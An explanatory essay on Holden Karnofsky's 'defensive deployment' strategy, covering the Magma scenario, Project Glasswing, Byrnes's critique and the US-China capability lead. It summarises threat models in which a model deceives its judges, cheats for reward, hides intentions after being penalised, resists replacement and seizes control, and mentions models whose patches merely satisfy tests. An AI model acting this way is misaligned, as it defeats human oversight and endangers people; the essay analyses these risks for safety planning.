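# Defensive deployment: Holden Karnofsky's proposal for using aligned AI against the risks from less careful developers

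## What problem is defensive deployment meant to solve?

Defensive deployment is a proposed strategy for a company that has built very powerful AI and has good grounds to think the AI is safe. The company deploys the AI quickly, rather than holding it back, to reduce the danger from AI that less careful developers are building. Holden Karnofsky proposed the idea in a series of essays in 2022, while he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Since January 2025 he has worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

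The essays concern transformative AI. Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, uses the term for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in scientific and technical research. Such AI is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend and misaligned if it pursues aims they did not intend. Karnofsky fears that misaligned AI this powerful could defeat humanity and take control. Beyond the technical question of how to build aligned AI, he raises a strategic question he calls the "deployment problem", which is how and when a company should build and use powerful AI when it is unsure both how safe the AI is and how close its rivals are.

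### Action risk and inaction risk

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, distinguishes two risks for a careful AI company. Action risk is the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk is the risk that someone else's AI causes one because the company held back. Inaction risk may well be larger, since a developer that goes ahead when a careful one stops is probably less careful.

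Cotra's essay explains how a well-meaning company could run into action risk. The company trains a model by rewarding it when human judges approve of its work. Judges make systematic mistakes, so the model can sometimes get more reward by deceiving them than by doing what they want. A model that understands its own training will then learn to always look safe and to cheat when cheating increases its reward. While people remain in control, the damage is limited. Once many copies of the model are running research that nobody can follow in detail, the best way to achieve almost any aim may be to take control from the people who give the rewards. If the company catches an early attempt and penalises it, the model may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

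So good behaviour in testing proves less than it seems to, and a company might make its AI safe enough to sell with much less work than it would need to keep it from causing a catastrophe. Ordinary commercial pressure rewards only making the AI safe enough to sell.

In *Racing through a minefield*, an essay for general readers on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2022) compares AI development to a race in which any runner who moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger everyone. He distinguishes cautious actors, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, from incautious ones, who do not. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors can together "contain" the incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. If the cautious actors give up AI development, they will probably end up with weaker systems than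 the incautious actors they need to contain.

A technical solution to alignment would not remove the risk from less careful developers. Even if safe, powerful AI took only about 10% more effort to build than the dangerous kind, Karnofsky would find the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers might not put in the extra effort.

He has since applied the argument to Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he says he thinks too many AI developers do not believe in the risks or do not mind taking them. He therefore rejects the common view that all developers would like to slow down and speed up only because they fear one another. If Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, he expects its rivals would be delighted and would find recruiting easier. He expects progress would slow only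 a little even if everyone who considers AI very dangerous stayed away from AI companies.

This is a change of emphasis from the 2022 essays, which discussed at length the case of two companies that would each prefer to go slowly and race only because of the other. A deal between the two could end that kind of race, but it wouldn't help with a developer that never wanted to slow down, which is the kind defensive deployment mainly targets. Estimating how many such developers there are requires judging other people's motives, and Karnofsky has a large financial stake in the answer because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president.

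Inaction risk has also influenced company policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for limiting catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates the precautions the company plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it made the change because the strongest safeguards in the old policy might be impossible without collective action. A company worried only about action risk would have little reason to separate the two sets of precautions, since it could always stop development.

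### The nearcast

Advice on this subject depends heavily on when and how transformative AI arrives, and a step that helps in one future can do harm in another. Karnofsky addressed this difficulty with what he called a nearcast, an attempt to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming it arrives in a world much like today's. He modelled the word on "nowcast", an estimate of who would win an election held today, which is easier to make than a forecast of the actual result months later.

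Karnofsky argues that a nearcast gives people a definite starting point for asking how the real future is likely to differ. He adds that the assumption fits best if transformative AI comes soon, which is also when thinking ahead is most useful, because people will have the least time to think once events begin. Repeating the exercise every few years would show how the advice changes as the world does. He concedes that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. He writes the scenario in the present tense with few caveats, so when he says alignment is difficult, he means that it is difficult in the scenario.

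The method assumes that the world is still much like today's when transformative AI is a year away, so the change from one to the other must be very abrupt. Karnofsky names this as a key way in which reality will probably differ. Cotra likewise calls the underlying story very unlikely to happen in its exact form. She mainly expects slower progress, with companies training and releasing models continuously for years and no real line between the laboratory and the outside world. Each company would then make many small deployment decisions instead of one momentous one, each about a model slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than those already in use. Karnofsky thought the single decision was easier to analyse and hoped to apply the lessons to this more gradual case.

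### Magma and IAIA

The company in the scenario is Magma, a fictional AI developer that Karnofsky borrowed from Cotra's essay. Its leaders have good reason to think they can develop transformative AI within a year, using a method Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, people give a model a thumbs up or thumbs down on a very wide range of work, from writing software to making forecasts, until it is very good at earning approval.

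Magma also has more than six months, but less than two years, to take special safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something comparable. It might have this margin because of better funding, algorithms or staff, or because its nearest rivals are about as careful as it is. The whole scenario could last longer, because Magma spends much of it trying to stay ahead and may succeed.

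Both limits matter to the argument. If Magma had no margin, any delay for safety would let a competitor take the lead. Magma could wait until it was sure if it had unlimited time, because there would be no inaction risk.

The rest of the world has changed little. AI has many new commercial uses, but it does not yet fully automate science. World economic growth is not "explosive", which Karnofsky defines as more than 30% a year. Researchers still understand little of what goes on inside a model.

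Karnofsky adds a second fictional body, the International AI Agency (IAIA), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. He leaves its legal form open. It could be a private nonprofit that companies allow to monitor them, an agency backed by a treaty, or something in between. For most of the scenario, its main tool is informal legitimacy. It has attracted leading experts, its recommendations are well argued, and governments generally follow them by default. It might also have formal powers. For instance, a legislature could authorise its government in advance to act on IAIA's advice.

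Nothing like IAIA existed in 2022. Karnofsky thought the groundwork for one should arguably have begun already, such as working out how to monitor AI projects and how to tell whether an AI system is dangerous, but he did not favour pushing for an actual regulator yet.

### The three phases

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases and warns that the boundaries could be blurred in practice.

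Phase 1 is the period before anyone has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma may not have built transformative AI yet, or it may have built it but not trust it enough to use it. Its main task is alignment work. It also needs very strong security to keep thieves from copying its models and to contain those models in case they are misaligned. Karnofsky proposes that it seek deals with other developers, such as sharing safety research, exchanging shares or merging, so that each company has less reason to hurry. Companies would have to design these deals carefully to comply with antitrust law.

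Throughout, Magma should also be selective about what it shares. It can publish safety techniques widely, since they help even careless developers do less harm. Demonstrating what its newest model can do may alert people to the danger, but it may also spur an incautious developer to race harder, so Magma might show it only to developers it considers cautious. It should not share the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) with anyone, because whoever has them can run a copy of the system cheaply. IAIA monitors the other companies and presses them to behave as Magma does.

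Defensive deployment belongs to Phase 2, which starts when Magma is confident that its AI is both powerful and aligned, while less cautious actors may still deploy dangerous systems. Until then, Magma's AI is mainly a source of action risk. In Phase 2, it can help reduce inaction risk, for example by finding security flaws before a misaligned system exploits them. The work of Phase 1 continues during Phase 2.

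Phase 3 starts when misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat, even from incautious developers. The main dangers then come from humans. The greatest is that people or governments will use obedient, very powerful AI to seize power.

Karnofsky dislikes saying that a company has "solved the alignment problem" by Phase 2, because he expects a series of alignment problems, one for each new level of capability. A company that has aligned today's systems may fail to align the next ones. At the start of Phase 2, Magma is therefore confident only about particular systems in particular uses, and it has to establish that confidence again whenever it builds a stronger system.

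### What the scenario takes for granted

The proposal rests on a number of assumptions, most of them favourable to Magma:

- Misalignment is a real danger that developers can overcome. In the scenario the simplest way of training transformative AI produces systems that try to overpower humanity, and developers cannot easily tell whether a given system is of this kind. Yet Karnofsky considers the risk "serious but not inevitable" and expects that taking it more seriously will reduce it. If alignment were hopeless, Phase 2 would never begin; if it came free, careless developers would pose much less of a threat.
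- Magma is ahead. Defensive deployment needs safe AI that is at least as powerful, taken together, as the dangerous AI it is meant to counter, and whether such a lead can last is uncertain. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky expected at least a couple of other companies to have models about as good as Anthropic's.
- Magma and IAIA are good actors and regard each other as such. Karnofsky means that they in fact do what they can for humanity's long-run future, which is more than meaning well. He calls the set-up relatively rosy and adopts it to bring as many strategies as possible into view. Without that trust, Magma would fall back on measures that do not need IAIA's cooperation, and IAIA might treat Magma as an adversary.

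Karnofsky's scenario aims for a world where advanced technology is safe and widely available, and the same governments rule the same populations as before. He thinks improving on those arrangements is a task for the whole world, not for one company or its AI. He hoped to describe an outcome that many parties could accept even if none thought it ideal. This goal is only a default, and he suggests that if several actors in Phase 3 had a credible chance of becoming a permanent global hegemon, companies like Magma might help a beneficial coalition prevail.

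### Where the name comes from

The idea slightly predates the term "defensive deployment." In August 2022, Karnofsky listed "defense/deterrence/hardening" among the things Magma could do with aligned AI. He meant that if aligned systems were at work throughout the economy, it would be harder for misaligned systems of similar ability to cause trouble. He separately listed help with alignment research, with coordination between companies and governments, and with enforcing rules. He kept the phrase in his longer treatment of the deployment problem, where he added IAIA and the three phases.

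Karnofsky introduced the name "defensive deployment" in the minefield essay of 22 December 2022, a condensed version of that longer treatment. It is the last of six kinds of action he recommends to cautious actors, after alignment, threat assessment (measuring and demonstrating how dangerous AI is), avoiding races, selective information sharing and global monitoring. He defines it as "deploying AI systems only when they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe", but then deploying them urgently to help prevent problems from less cautious developers' AI. The new term is broader than the old phrase because it covers both using safe AI to advance the other five kinds of action and the protection that comes from wide use of safe AI.

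## What would the company do with its aligned AI?

Karnofsky lists six uses for AI that is powerful and aligned. Magma could find and fix security holes, compete with dangerous AI in the economy, detect and obstruct it, help enforce agreements, research how to align stronger systems, and get strategic advice. He does not rank them, because he thinks the right order depends too much on the details of the situation. Some may not be feasible, depending on what Magma's AI turns out to be good at.

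AI companies have since put one of these uses, security, into practice on a large scale. Their efforts test only one part of Karnofsky's proposal, and the companies do not describe their work as an application of it.

### Finding and fixing security holes

A misaligned AI with internet access could break into computers through software flaws and run copies of itself there. If Magma's AI finds those flaws first and the owners fix them, a misaligned AI of similar capability has fewer ways in. Magma could sell this service or give it away, and governments could run it as a public programme. If IAIA had the authority, it might require security audits and repairs, including at government bodies.

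Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, puts much of this into practice. Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and warned that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". This resembles Karnofsky's inaction risk, though Anthropic was mainly worried about people using AI to attack, while he is mainly worried about AI that attacks on its own.

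Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic concluded that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from June, it said that it had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

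Outsiders can follow only one part of the project, in which Anthropic scans open-source software. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic published these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
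| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, published a much harsher account. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Poireault calls these flaws validated, which overstates the checking, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside review.

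Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the figures 217 and 629 differ because they are counted differently. 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger have the status "fixed", while maintainers have released fixes for 629 reported flaws, whether or not they answered the report. Even by the larger count, only about one in eight reported flaws has a patch, and users are not protected until they install it.

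VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15. Over the same period, the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. The review attributes this to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If so, some of the duplicates reflect real security improvements, though Glasswing didn't cause them.

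The quality of the reports is a problem too. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 of the reports they received. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the figure would be the same if fixes had come out before attackers could act.

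The public numbers leave out some of the best results. Cornelißen points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without an entry in the ledger. Companies also tend to fix their own code faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said this was fast largely because the customers could change the code themselves, without going through volunteers.

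One way to relieve the bottleneck is to have the people who know the software check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans for projects that sign up. The projects' maintainers then sort the findings themselves, which moves much of the work onto people who were already short of time.

The company could also have AI write the patches. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested this at a research lab belonging to the password-manager company 1Password. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws, varying the instructions and the way the models worked. Few patches met the standard for passing, which was to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. The models often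 repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The researchers picked hard cases, so ordinary flaws may be easier, but the results are a reason to keep skilled engineers involved.

The first half of Karnofsky's mechanism, finding flaws, works at scale because AI can do it faster than people ever have. The second half, fixing them before an attacker exploits them, still depends on human labour. Anthropic itself says that the period of finding flaws quickly but fixing them slowly brings new risks.

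Some weaknesses cannot be patched. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so organisations have to replace the affected methods. Newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are not affected. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They also brought forward their own switch to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), they will not publish their methods.

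The company warned defenders and withheld the details that would help attackers, which is a good example of what a careful developer can do with a lead. But two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, which suggests a third could soon do the same. Defenders may not have enough time to complete a switch of this size.

### Competing with dangerous AI

A misaligned AI that wanted power would need money, equipment and human allies. If aligned AI were already doing much of the world's work, a misaligned system would have to offer something better or cheaper to get them. Magma would contribute by selling useful products or giving them away. Karnofsky thinks the competition would lower a misaligned system's chance of success and might discourage it from trying. It would also lower the profits careless developers could expect from deploying AI they had not made safe.

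This works only while safe AI is at least as capable as dangerous AI. Ordinary competition between AI companies is a poor test of it, because nobody knows which of their systems, if any, would seize power given the chance. Competition also does little to stop an AI that steals what it needs, which is one reason the proposal needs better security.

Karnofsky suggests that Magma could also use its products as a bargaining tool. It might offer them only to states that accept certain rules, such as letting IAIA monitor AI projects on their territory and perhaps shut down dangerous ones. A government that refused would have to do without tools its neighbours were using. But dangerous AI would face less competition in any state left out, and that state would have a stronger reason to build powerful AI of its own.

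### Detecting dangerous AI and enforcing agreements

Magma could have its AI search public data and data from its own products for signs of active misaligned systems. It could then expose those systems and help others obstruct them. Magma could also supply companies and governments with tools for spotting dangerous actions, whether by an AI alone or by people using one. If IAIA had enough authority, it might go further and require organisations to let "monitor AIs" watch for misaligned systems in certain settings and perhaps block them, although Karnofsky expects the details to be hard to work out.

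Similar tools could help IAIA enforce agreements, such as a rule that nobody may develop AI above a certain level of capability without passing safety tests. Companies could also make their own deals. Two rivals might let each other's AI inspect their projects for signs of danger, using systems designed to report only relevant findings and keep trade secrets private. A company that wanted to slow down could then check that its rival was slowing down too.

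These measures help little if the other side sees no danger, so Karnofsky also wants AI to produce evidence of it, such as demonstrations of how an AI system could come to do harm. He considers forcible enforcement as well, with AI supplying governments with surveillance or military technology.

### Limiting misuse

All of these uses give more people access to powerful, obedient AI, and Karnofsky admits that he has little earlier work to draw on about preventing misuse. The company could deploy the AI mostly where regulators can oversee it and where governments will not use it for totalitarian ends. It could also design the AI to refuse to help with crimes and with some legal but dangerous acts. The AI's refusals could depend on who is asking, much as a background check can determine which weapons a person may buy.

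Karnofsky leaves open who should decide what counts as dangerous. He reports an AI researcher's impression that it is fairly easy to train a model to refuse and for others to remove the refusals with further training.

Anthropic already varies its restrictions by user. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models for legitimate work without some of the safeguards that normally block hacking. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October 2026 the company had merged this program with Glasswing into three tiers of access.

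The need for such tiers is a difficulty for the proposal, because an AI can be perfectly aligned, in the sense of doing what its users want, and still be too dangerous to sell widely. A company with such an AI cannot count on the broad rollout that Karnofsky hopes for. In May 2026, Anthropic said it was not releasing models like Mythos Preview to the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of them. Eleven days later, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

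### Aligning stronger systems

Magma could also use its safe AI to work out how to align the next, more powerful generation, and share the methods with everyone, including competitors. A rival that would never fund the research might still adopt a finished method if it were cheap and easy to use. IAIA could encourage adoption by requiring any system above a certain level to do as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best methods available. Karnofsky thinks a big enough success with this research could nearly eliminate action risk and greatly reduce inaction risk.

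Much of this research could consist of AI systems checking one another. Karnofsky suggests using several systems with different abilities and incentives. Some could examine another system's reasoning and internal workings, or argue that it was deceiving people. Others could point out risks in how Magma trains its models and suggest improvements. If this goes well, AI might eventually take over much of the work of aligning its successors.

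People would still have to judge whether the research was sound. The faults Magma fears most are hard to measure because a capable system hides them, and they would appear in models stronger than the ones doing the research.

Strategic advice would be even harder to check. Karnofsky imagines "advisor AI" that would help Magma and IAIA predict where the next dangers are likely to come from, or decide on what terms AI companies should merge or cooperate. It might devise a plan for governing AI worldwide, with arguments good enough to persuade governments to adopt it. People can test a security patch within days, but they might not find out for years whether such a plan was good. A misaligned adviser could do great harm with arguments that merely sounded right.

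### How the uses form a cycle

Karnofsky mainly hopes that these uses will reinforce one another. Magma deploys powerful, safe AI before more dangerous actors can deploy anything comparable. Because people regard the AI as safe, they use it widely, and that brings in money and other resources. Magma then uses those resources, and the AI itself, to build the next generation and make it safe. If all goes well, the cautious developers and their AI stay ahead of the dangerous ones.

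Hardening the world only delays the danger, because other developers' AI keeps improving and may overcome existing defences. Karnofsky expects there could be many "rounds" of this. Suppose one round holds off the danger for a year. If Magma can build and align a stronger generation of AI in nine months, it starts the next round with three months to spare. If it needs fifteen months, it must either leave the world exposed for three months or deploy AI it does not yet trust.

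Glasswing is relevant to the first of those two lengths of time, because defences that people are slow to install gain less time than the AI's speed would suggest. How long the next generation takes depends partly on how much of the alignment research AI can do and how quickly people can check it.

The cycle does not have to go on for ever. Karnofsky thinks some of the other uses could reduce the danger more decisively than hardening. Alignment methods might become so good and cheap that even careless developers used them, or monitoring might become reliable enough to stop every dangerous project. Until then, each generation has to be safe enough to help build its successor, and a fault that Magma misses in one could affect the next.

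### What should come first?

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) gives an order of priorities, which Karnofsky does not. It also advises a responsible developer called Magma, but this Magma has less of a lead. It is within a few months of the most advanced AI and expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years. Clymer calls the plan an informal summary of a worldview and says he holds many of its rankings weakly.

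His Magma has three goals. It should reduce the risks from its own AI, reduce the risks from other developers' AI, and gain access to more powerful AI that can help with both. It can reduce the risks from others in four ways:

- keep dangerous AI from spreading, above all by preventing theft
- make safety cheaper for other developers, for instance by sharing research
- give other developers stronger reasons to take safety seriously, through evidence, good example and regulation
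- defend the world against AI that nobody has made safe

These aims draw on the same staff, money and computing power, so Clymer sets different priorities for the periods before and after AI makes research on AI software about three times as fast. In the first period, he thinks Magma should improve its AI roughly as fast as it can. He expects systems at that stage to pose little risk of an extreme catastrophe, and he doubts that rivals would slow down if Magma did.

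Most of its spending on safety in this period should go toward preparing for later systems. The top priority is raising awareness of the risks, followed by getting ready to use AI for safety research, and then preparing extremely strong security. The second priority matters because if AI made safety research ten times as fast for eight months, it would produce more than six years of ordinary progress, and much of that would be wasted if nobody had worked out how to direct and check the research.

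Clymer thinks early preparation helps less with defending the world than with the other three ways of reducing the risks from other developers. The systems that matter most would be far more capable than people, and defending against them would probably take similarly capable AI, which could work out its own defensive uses. Magma might do better to build relationships with customers in the meantime, for example by winning military contracts or making advisory software for members of government.

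After the dividing line, Clymer is less sure. If developers can plausibly agree on a long pause, Magma should always choose one. Otherwise, it should automate its research if it is likely to keep up with the leaders. If it is likely to fall decisively behind, it should give up its place in the race and spend far more on safety while it still has influence.

This ranking is about what to prepare in advance, so it does not imply that defence matters less once powerful, aligned AI exists. Even as a guide to preparation, it looks doubtful after Glasswing, where the AI was ready before the people who had to check its findings and repair the software. Stronger AI could do more of the checking and write better patches, but hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers would still have to trust the changes and install them. A company can start earning their trust and helping them act faster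 long before it has the AI that Clymer has in mind.

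## Would aligned AI be enough to hold off dangerous AI?

Karnofsky's cycle depends on safe AI being able to contain dangerous AI once safe AI is in wide use. He admits that this containment might fail. Attack may be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe systems have several times their resources, or dangerous developers may put more into AI than careful ones do and pull ahead.

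The two problems are linked through the offence-defence balance, which is the amount of resources defenders need to stop an attacker with given resources. Suppose safe AI has ten times the resources of dangerous AI. The defenders can cope if stopping an attack takes five times the resources of carrying it out, but if it takes twenty times, they have to double their advantage or keep the attacker from getting started. The balance also varies between kinds of attack, and an attacker can pick the kind that takes the most resources to stop.

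### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fail to stop out-of-control AGI in many scenarios, for several reasons. AGI is roughly AI that can do the full range of what people can do.

Even with the help of good AGI, defending may be harder than attacking. Someone who releases a new pathogen needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. People also may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act. The more drastic its plan, the longer a sensible owner will spend checking it, while an out-of-control system can act without waiting for approval. Good AGI may also lack the resources it needs. And if some attacks leave no time to respond, it would have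 to prevent bad AGI from existing, which is far more intrusive than fixing software.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. That leaves extreme measures:

- forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI
- handing defence over to friendly AGI that is not "corrigible", meaning that people can no longer correct it or switch it off
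- building an enormous defence system against all AGI after one has caused a catastrophe

He thinks the world is unlikely to adopt any of them. AGI that is both safe and powerful enough is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use it aggressively, and a small mistake in carrying out such a plan could be disastrous. The second measure is especially hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's proposal, because Magma is never certain that its AI is aligned and so has good reason to keep the ability to switch it off.

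### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky responded in a later essay about whether humanity might avoid an AI takeover without much more effort on safety than it was already making. He liked Byrnes's discussion but did not find it decisive. He thinks Byrnes assumes that there are fairly straightforward ways to cause mass destruction that only draconian plans could stop, and he sees little sign of this in history. Capable people who want widespread destruction, even if it kills them too, are rare, but they do appear occasionally and have not achieved it. Individuals have done enormous harm by gaining followers or control of a government, but this is much slower and others can resist it.

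He also counts on competition from aligned AI throughout the economy to restrain misaligned systems and discourage them from attacking. If aligned systems greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, even a fairly small number of surviving people might be enough to stop a takeover. He also suspects that Byrnes overestimates the burden of alignment. If the burden is small, most developers will accept it and the large majority of systems will be aligned.

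His optimism is limited. He thinks there is more than a 10% chance of avoiding takeover in such a low-effort future. He accepts that heavily outnumbered AI might still cause an existential catastrophe, but he claims this should not be the default expectation.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks because past attackers had human abilities and few skilled helpers, and AI could remove both limits. AI would also help defenders, but not necessarily as much or as quickly. The point about survivors also sets a low standard for success, since an attack could kill billions of people without giving AI control of the world.

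Outnumbering dangerous AI systems with aligned ones may also help less than Karnofsky hopes. He tentatively expects AI research by AI to produce mainly systems much more capable than humans, rather than more systems of roughly human ability. If so, many older, aligned systems might be little use against one new system that is far ahead of them.

The reply does little to address the concern about trust. Project Glasswing supports Byrnes on this point, since AI found flaws much faster than people could check and repair them.

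### Defence when there are many AI systems

The law also makes defense harder. A company may protect its clients' computers, but breaking into a stranger's server to delete a dangerous AI would usually be a crime. Police can act only within their own territory, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. The owner of the dangerous system may not believe it is dangerous, or may want it to take over. Misaligned AI can ignore the law and steal money, hijack computers and blackmail people. Staying within the law does bring defenders some benefits, including public trust, legal access to money and staff, and help from the authorities.

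Imperfect defences are usually combined in layers, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get through, but a hundred attempts would still have about a 55% chance of at least one success. Real layers are rarely independent, because a system clever enough to fool one safety test may fool the next. The layers also have to cover every route to catastrophe. Excellent cybersecurity, for example, wouldn't stop someone from making a pathogen without breaking into a computer.

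Deterrence is uncertain too. A misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it within months has little to lose by attacking early, even if the attack is likely to fail. A failed attack could help defenders if it alerts everyone to the danger.

The dispute remains unsettled, but Karnofsky's hope is most plausible where defenders can permanently remove a weakness, such as a software flaw, and least plausible where one successful attack is enough and the response takes months.

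### How long does a lead last?

Karnofsky assumes Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. The closest real measurements of such a lead compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. Chris McGuire gave an expert estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

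| Comparison | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models, on CAISI's tests | CAISI | about 8 months |
| The same model, on tests that DeepSeek chose | CAISI | about 2 months |
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Chinese and US models in July 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations | 6 to 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |

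CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It fits trend lines to the best models from each country and measures how many months apart the lines are. On CAISI's ability scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times as high.

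The gap was much wider in some fields than in others. The two models scored 100% and 97% in a mathematics competition, but 71% and 32% on difficult hacking challenges. Hacking matters more for defensive deployment, so an average over all fields may understate the useful part of the lead.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, describes the gap between the top US and Chinese models as almost completely closed. According to Business Today (2026), the same report put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The choice of tests matters, and a small difference in score can represent many months of work.

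Companies also release models in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare a trailing model with the next leading model above or below it, or fit smooth lines to both groups, and that each choice gives a different estimate of the lag in months.

The gap between a leading Chinese model and the top closed models changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 53 for the leading OpenAI and Google models. By early December, the Chinese model was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

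No American company appears to lead the others by as much as Magma does. Public scores may understate the gap because companies keep some models private, but unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in cryptography at about the same time.

Karnofsky partly allows for this, since Magma's nearest rivals may be as careful as it is. In that case, the lead that matters is the one careful developers as a group have over careless ones. If the American leaders are careful and the Chinese companies are not, that lead is near the bottom of his range. Either assumption could be wrong, because nationality is a poor guide to caution. A lead of a few months might also matter more in the future than it does now. Karnofsky thought that only months could separate AI of roughly human ability from far stronger AI, and that those months might still be enough time for a great deal of work.

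### Distillation

Wide deployment can itself shorten the lead through distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves much of the work of figuring out how to produce such answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use.

The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused six Chinese companies of distillation on a huge scale, probably with their government's knowledge. The agencies said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and greatly shortened their development times. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. Moonshot, one of the six, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3,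 the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

The commentator 佘 (2026) recounts in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own model design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That counts against the idea that Chinese progress is all copying, though Moonshot could have collected data earlier. McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude, but he also says distillation can replace only part of the training process, so both sides may be partly right.

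The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI's data give its release date as 29 September 2025. The mistake does not refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

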